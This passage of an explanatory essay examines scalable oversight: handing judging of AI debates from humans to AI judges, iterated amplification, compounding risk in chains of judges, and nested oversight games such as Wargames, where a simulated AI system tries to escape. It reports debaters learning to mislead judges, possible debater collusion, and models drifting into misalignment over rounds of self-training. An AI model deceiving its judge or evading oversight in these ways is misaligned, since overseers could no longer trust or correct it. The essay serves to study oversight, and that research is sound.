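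The researcher and the critic disagreed most about whether RLHF works today. The researcher thought it did, while the critic thought it only covered up problems. If the critic is right, developers have no suitable first judge.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that people only need to build a first model that helps them make faster progress on alignment, and that this model doesn't have to be fully aligned. This is partly true of judges too, since a model that refuses too many harmless requests may still spot an arithmetic error. But people can evaluate a research assistant's work before using it, whereas most of a judge's verdicts are used in training without anyone reading them.

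Debate adds a difficulty because the model that becomes the next judge has just been trained to win verdicts. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model had also learned, in the role of Bob, to mislead the judge. The trained model was never used as the judge, so the results don't show whether it would have judged better or only been more deceptive.

### When could people hand over the job?

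People could instead judge the early debates themselves and hand over the role once debate has trained a good enough model. After Kenton and colleagues published their 2024 study of weak models judging stronger ones, one of the researchers explained in an online discussion that the team used AI judges mainly to do research faster. The team expected to use human judges to align a real model, and would want much more evidence before relying on AI judges. The same researcher suggested elsewhere that debate might work even for superintelligent systems if people eventually let powerful AI do the judging.

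A reader asked what would happen once no human could judge the debates well, since nobody could then provide good verdicts for training an AI judge. The reply was that people would judge when it mattered, but that doesn't help if they can't judge well. The handover from human judges to an AI judge has to happen while people can still tell whether the AI judges well.

Checking an AI judge takes people far less work than judging every debate themselves. If they re-judge 300 randomly chosen debates and agree with the AI judge every time, they can be 95% confident that it disagrees with them on fewer than 1% of such debates. At ten minutes per debate, this takes 50 hours, so developers could repeat it for every new judge. But a random sample is a poor way to find a rare weakness that debaters could exploit. If only one debate in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, a sample of 300 will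 probably contain none.

The handover could also be gradual. An AI judge might take over debates about algebra years before debates about economic policy. But developers have little experience to guide them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

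### A person helped by copies of the model

In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the current model, and the next model learns from those answers. Irving and colleagues describe three modules:

- The **Answerer** takes a question and gives an answer.
- The **Questioner** breaks a question into smaller ones.
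- The **Checker** combines the answers to the smaller questions into an answer to the original one.

A person can act as the Questioner and the Checker at first. Because human time is scarce, models also learn both jobs by imitating people.

Suppose a person can compare two holiday destinations but can't choose from a longer list. The first model learns from the person's comparisons. To choose from four destinations, the person has two copies of the model each pick the better of two, then compares their picks. The second model learns to choose from four directly, and with two copies of it the person can choose from eight. The person never compares more than two destinations at a time, but the tenth model can choose from 1,024.

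This approach avoids the sequence that creates the bootstrapping problem, in which the judge model must reach human level before debaters can be trained. At each stage, a person supervises with the current model's help, so supervision improves along with the model.

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they consider the two roughly equivalent. The Answerer resembles a debater and the Checker resembles the judge. The main difference is that the Questioner imitates the questions people ask, while an opposing debater learns to ask whatever will expose a mistake. If developers instead trained the Questioner to expose the Answerer's mistakes, amplification would become much more like debate. In complexity theory both methods reach PSPACE, which can be defined either by games with polynomially many moves or by recursively splitting a question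 into parts, to a polynomial depth.

Errors can still build up differently in the two methods. With amplification, the best of the 1,024 destinations must win ten comparisons. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of error, the best destination wins all ten about 90% of the time. A debate about the same list takes only one comparison, between Alice's choice and Bob's. Debate also works when no person could think of the right smaller questions, but only if Bob can find the flaw.

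Amplification makes the judge's task smaller, as debate does, but it still needs a learned judge because the Checker has to imitate people's judgment. A critic of amplification argued in another online discussion that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole. For example, two copies of a model might each recommend a safe dose of a different drug, when the two drugs are dangerous together. The person combining the answers would have to think to ask whether the drugs are safe to combine.

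### How small risks add up

Suppose each new model has a 95% chance of staying aligned if the model that judged it was aligned, and the steps are independent. The chance that ten steps in a row succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is about 36%. For a 95% chance that ten steps all succeed, developers would need each one to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

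These figures change considerably if developers test each new model before letting it judge, discard any that fails, and train a replacement with the same trusted judge. Assume for simplicity that the tests never reject an aligned model.

| Share of misaligned models that the tests catch | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 97% |

Developers might also restore alignment after a misaligned model enters the chain. Suppose they have a 50% chance of noticing and fixing the problem at each later step. If a is the chance that the current model is aligned, the chance for the next one is 0.95a + 0.5(1 − a). This chance approaches about 91% as the chain gets longer. Even if the first judge is certainly misaligned, it reaches 83% after three steps.

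This is the best answer to the objection that the chain starts with a flawed judge, because the flaw needn't be permanent. But whoever or whatever repairs the flaw must not share it. A 50% chance of repair also gets less realistic as models become more capable than the people checking them.

The steps may not be independent either. If the 5% risk is that the whole method is unsound, so that either every step works or none does, ten steps are as safe as one. If a slightly misaligned judge makes its successor more likely to be badly misaligned, the chance of success could be much lower than 60%.

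Gradual change is easy to miss when developers compare each model only with the one before it. Suppose they reject any new judge whose verdicts differ from its predecessor's in more than 3% of debates. Each successor could differ in 2% of debates and pass, yet the tenth could disagree with the original in as many as 20%. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for models that repeatedly improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the first model. People would still have to look at the disagreements, because a better judge ought to differ from the original wherever the original was wrong.

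Correcting a mistake also means correcting everything it has affected. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends tracking a mistake's effects across successive models. If people discover a blind spot in the third judge only when the sixth is in use, repairing the third isn't enough, because the later models have already learned from its verdicts.

### Do smaller steps make oversight safer?

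Developers can choose how large a step up in capability to take at each stage. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

They treat each step as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. Both have Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

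P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability. In the simplest version, the rating is flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises steadily, and levels off once more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses.

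To oversee a much stronger model, developers divide the gap in general ability into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. More steps mean an easier opponent at each step but more opportunities to fail.

The table applies their formula to a gap of 800 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The rows differ in how much the game favours the judge when judge and debater have the same general ability.

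| Judge's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Smaller steps help a great deal, up to a point, when the game already favours the judge, but they make matters worse when it doesn't. Staging therefore depends on the same assumption that Irving and colleagues made in 2018, that judging is easier than debating, and can't create that advantage itself.

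Engels and colleagues measured the advantage in four games. In their version of debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge with no access to the source text tried to pick the correct one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges with more general ability did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This is encouraging because each new judge would then do better than the last. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, greater ability in the judge or the debaters made little difference.

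They used these results to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. They measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
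| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite debate's result as the highest of the four games, but it is much less impressive than it looks because a judge who tosses a coin wins 50% of debates, while a player making random choices almost never wins the other games. Success rates also fall further as the gap grows.

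These figures don't predict how well a real chain would work. Engels and colleagues played single rounds between existing models and calculated the rest. They didn't train any model on the verdicts, and they assumed that a Houdini that lost could be trusted as the next Guard, even though catching a model in one lie doesn't make it honest. They also acknowledge that mistakes at one step could affect the next, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

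Even a reliable chain becomes risky if developers have to repeat the process indefinitely. Engels and colleagues suggest expressing this risk as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to 50%. If each new generation carries an independent 5% risk of permanent failure, the half-life is about 13.5 generations, or just under seven years at two generations a year.

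### Chains that researchers have run

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a chain of models in which each model taught a larger one. A small additional network uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate whether each of the teacher's answers is correct, and the student learns only from the answers rated most likely to be correct.

In a single step on general knowledge, a teacher that was 43.1% accurate trained a student that was already 73.8% accurate. Training on a random selection of the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy only to 74.7%. Training on the trusted answers raised it to 80.9%, almost as high as the 81.2% it reached with correct answers. On chess puzzles, the researchers ran a chain of models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy along the chain rose from 36.9% to 48.2% with the filter and from 30.1% to 39.1% without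 it.

A weak first teacher therefore doesn't have to limit the students that come after it, provided something can identify its mistakes. The filter had to learn to do this from questions with known answers, though not always the ones the student was studying. It worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The experiment also tested only ability, since nobody was trying to fool the teacher and the best move in chess doesn't depend on anyone's values.

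*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that became misaligned over repeated rounds of training on their own outputs, even though the initial outputs were safe. This happened in two families of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause. No outside judge corrected the models, so the result doesn't show whether regular human checks would prevent the misalignment.

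Judging skill may also suffer when models learn it from other models. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), researchers trained a model on official conference reviews of scientific papers and had it write new ones. They then trained further reviewers on mixtures of these and official reviews from the following year, with the model's reviews making up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of each mixture. The paper calls the resulting problem "scientific-judgment collapse". Reviewing papers is closer to judging debates than chess is, but the experiment had no opponent to point out mistakes.

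None of these experiments trained debaters, used them as judges and then repeated the cycle. Researchers could test this cycle on problems with known answers, hiding the answers from every model in the chain and using them only to measure each new judge's accuracy. This would show whether the judges improved and whether later judges kept the first judge's errors.

### What the first judge still has to provide

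If judges and debaters are improved in stages, training can begin without a human-level AI judge. People can judge the first debates, or a modestly capable model can judge debaters that are only slightly better than itself. Each judge has to withstand only part of the training, because a better one will replace it. In experiments with a weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues found signs that maintaining accuracy depended more on how quickly the judge deteriorated than on how good it was at the start, although a worse judge did slow learning.

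Improving judges and debaters in stages doesn't give a reason to trust the first judge, however. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that supervising one general AI system with another leads to an endless regress, since an adequate supervisor would itself need supervising. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a proof of safety, but weaker against developers who would accept a small, measured risk. A chain of supervisors that starts with human judges is also not endless. But adding more AI supervisors won't help if nobody has good reason to trust any of them.

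Training judges and debaters in stages solves much of the problem of ability, but the first judge still has to be aligned. The values it needs depend on the questions it will decide, but any fault that debaters can exploit may be passed on to later judges. Each time a new judge takes over, someone has to find both the faults it inherited and the ones it acquired. People can do this directly only while they can follow the debates, and after that they have to rely on the same methods they are trying to check.
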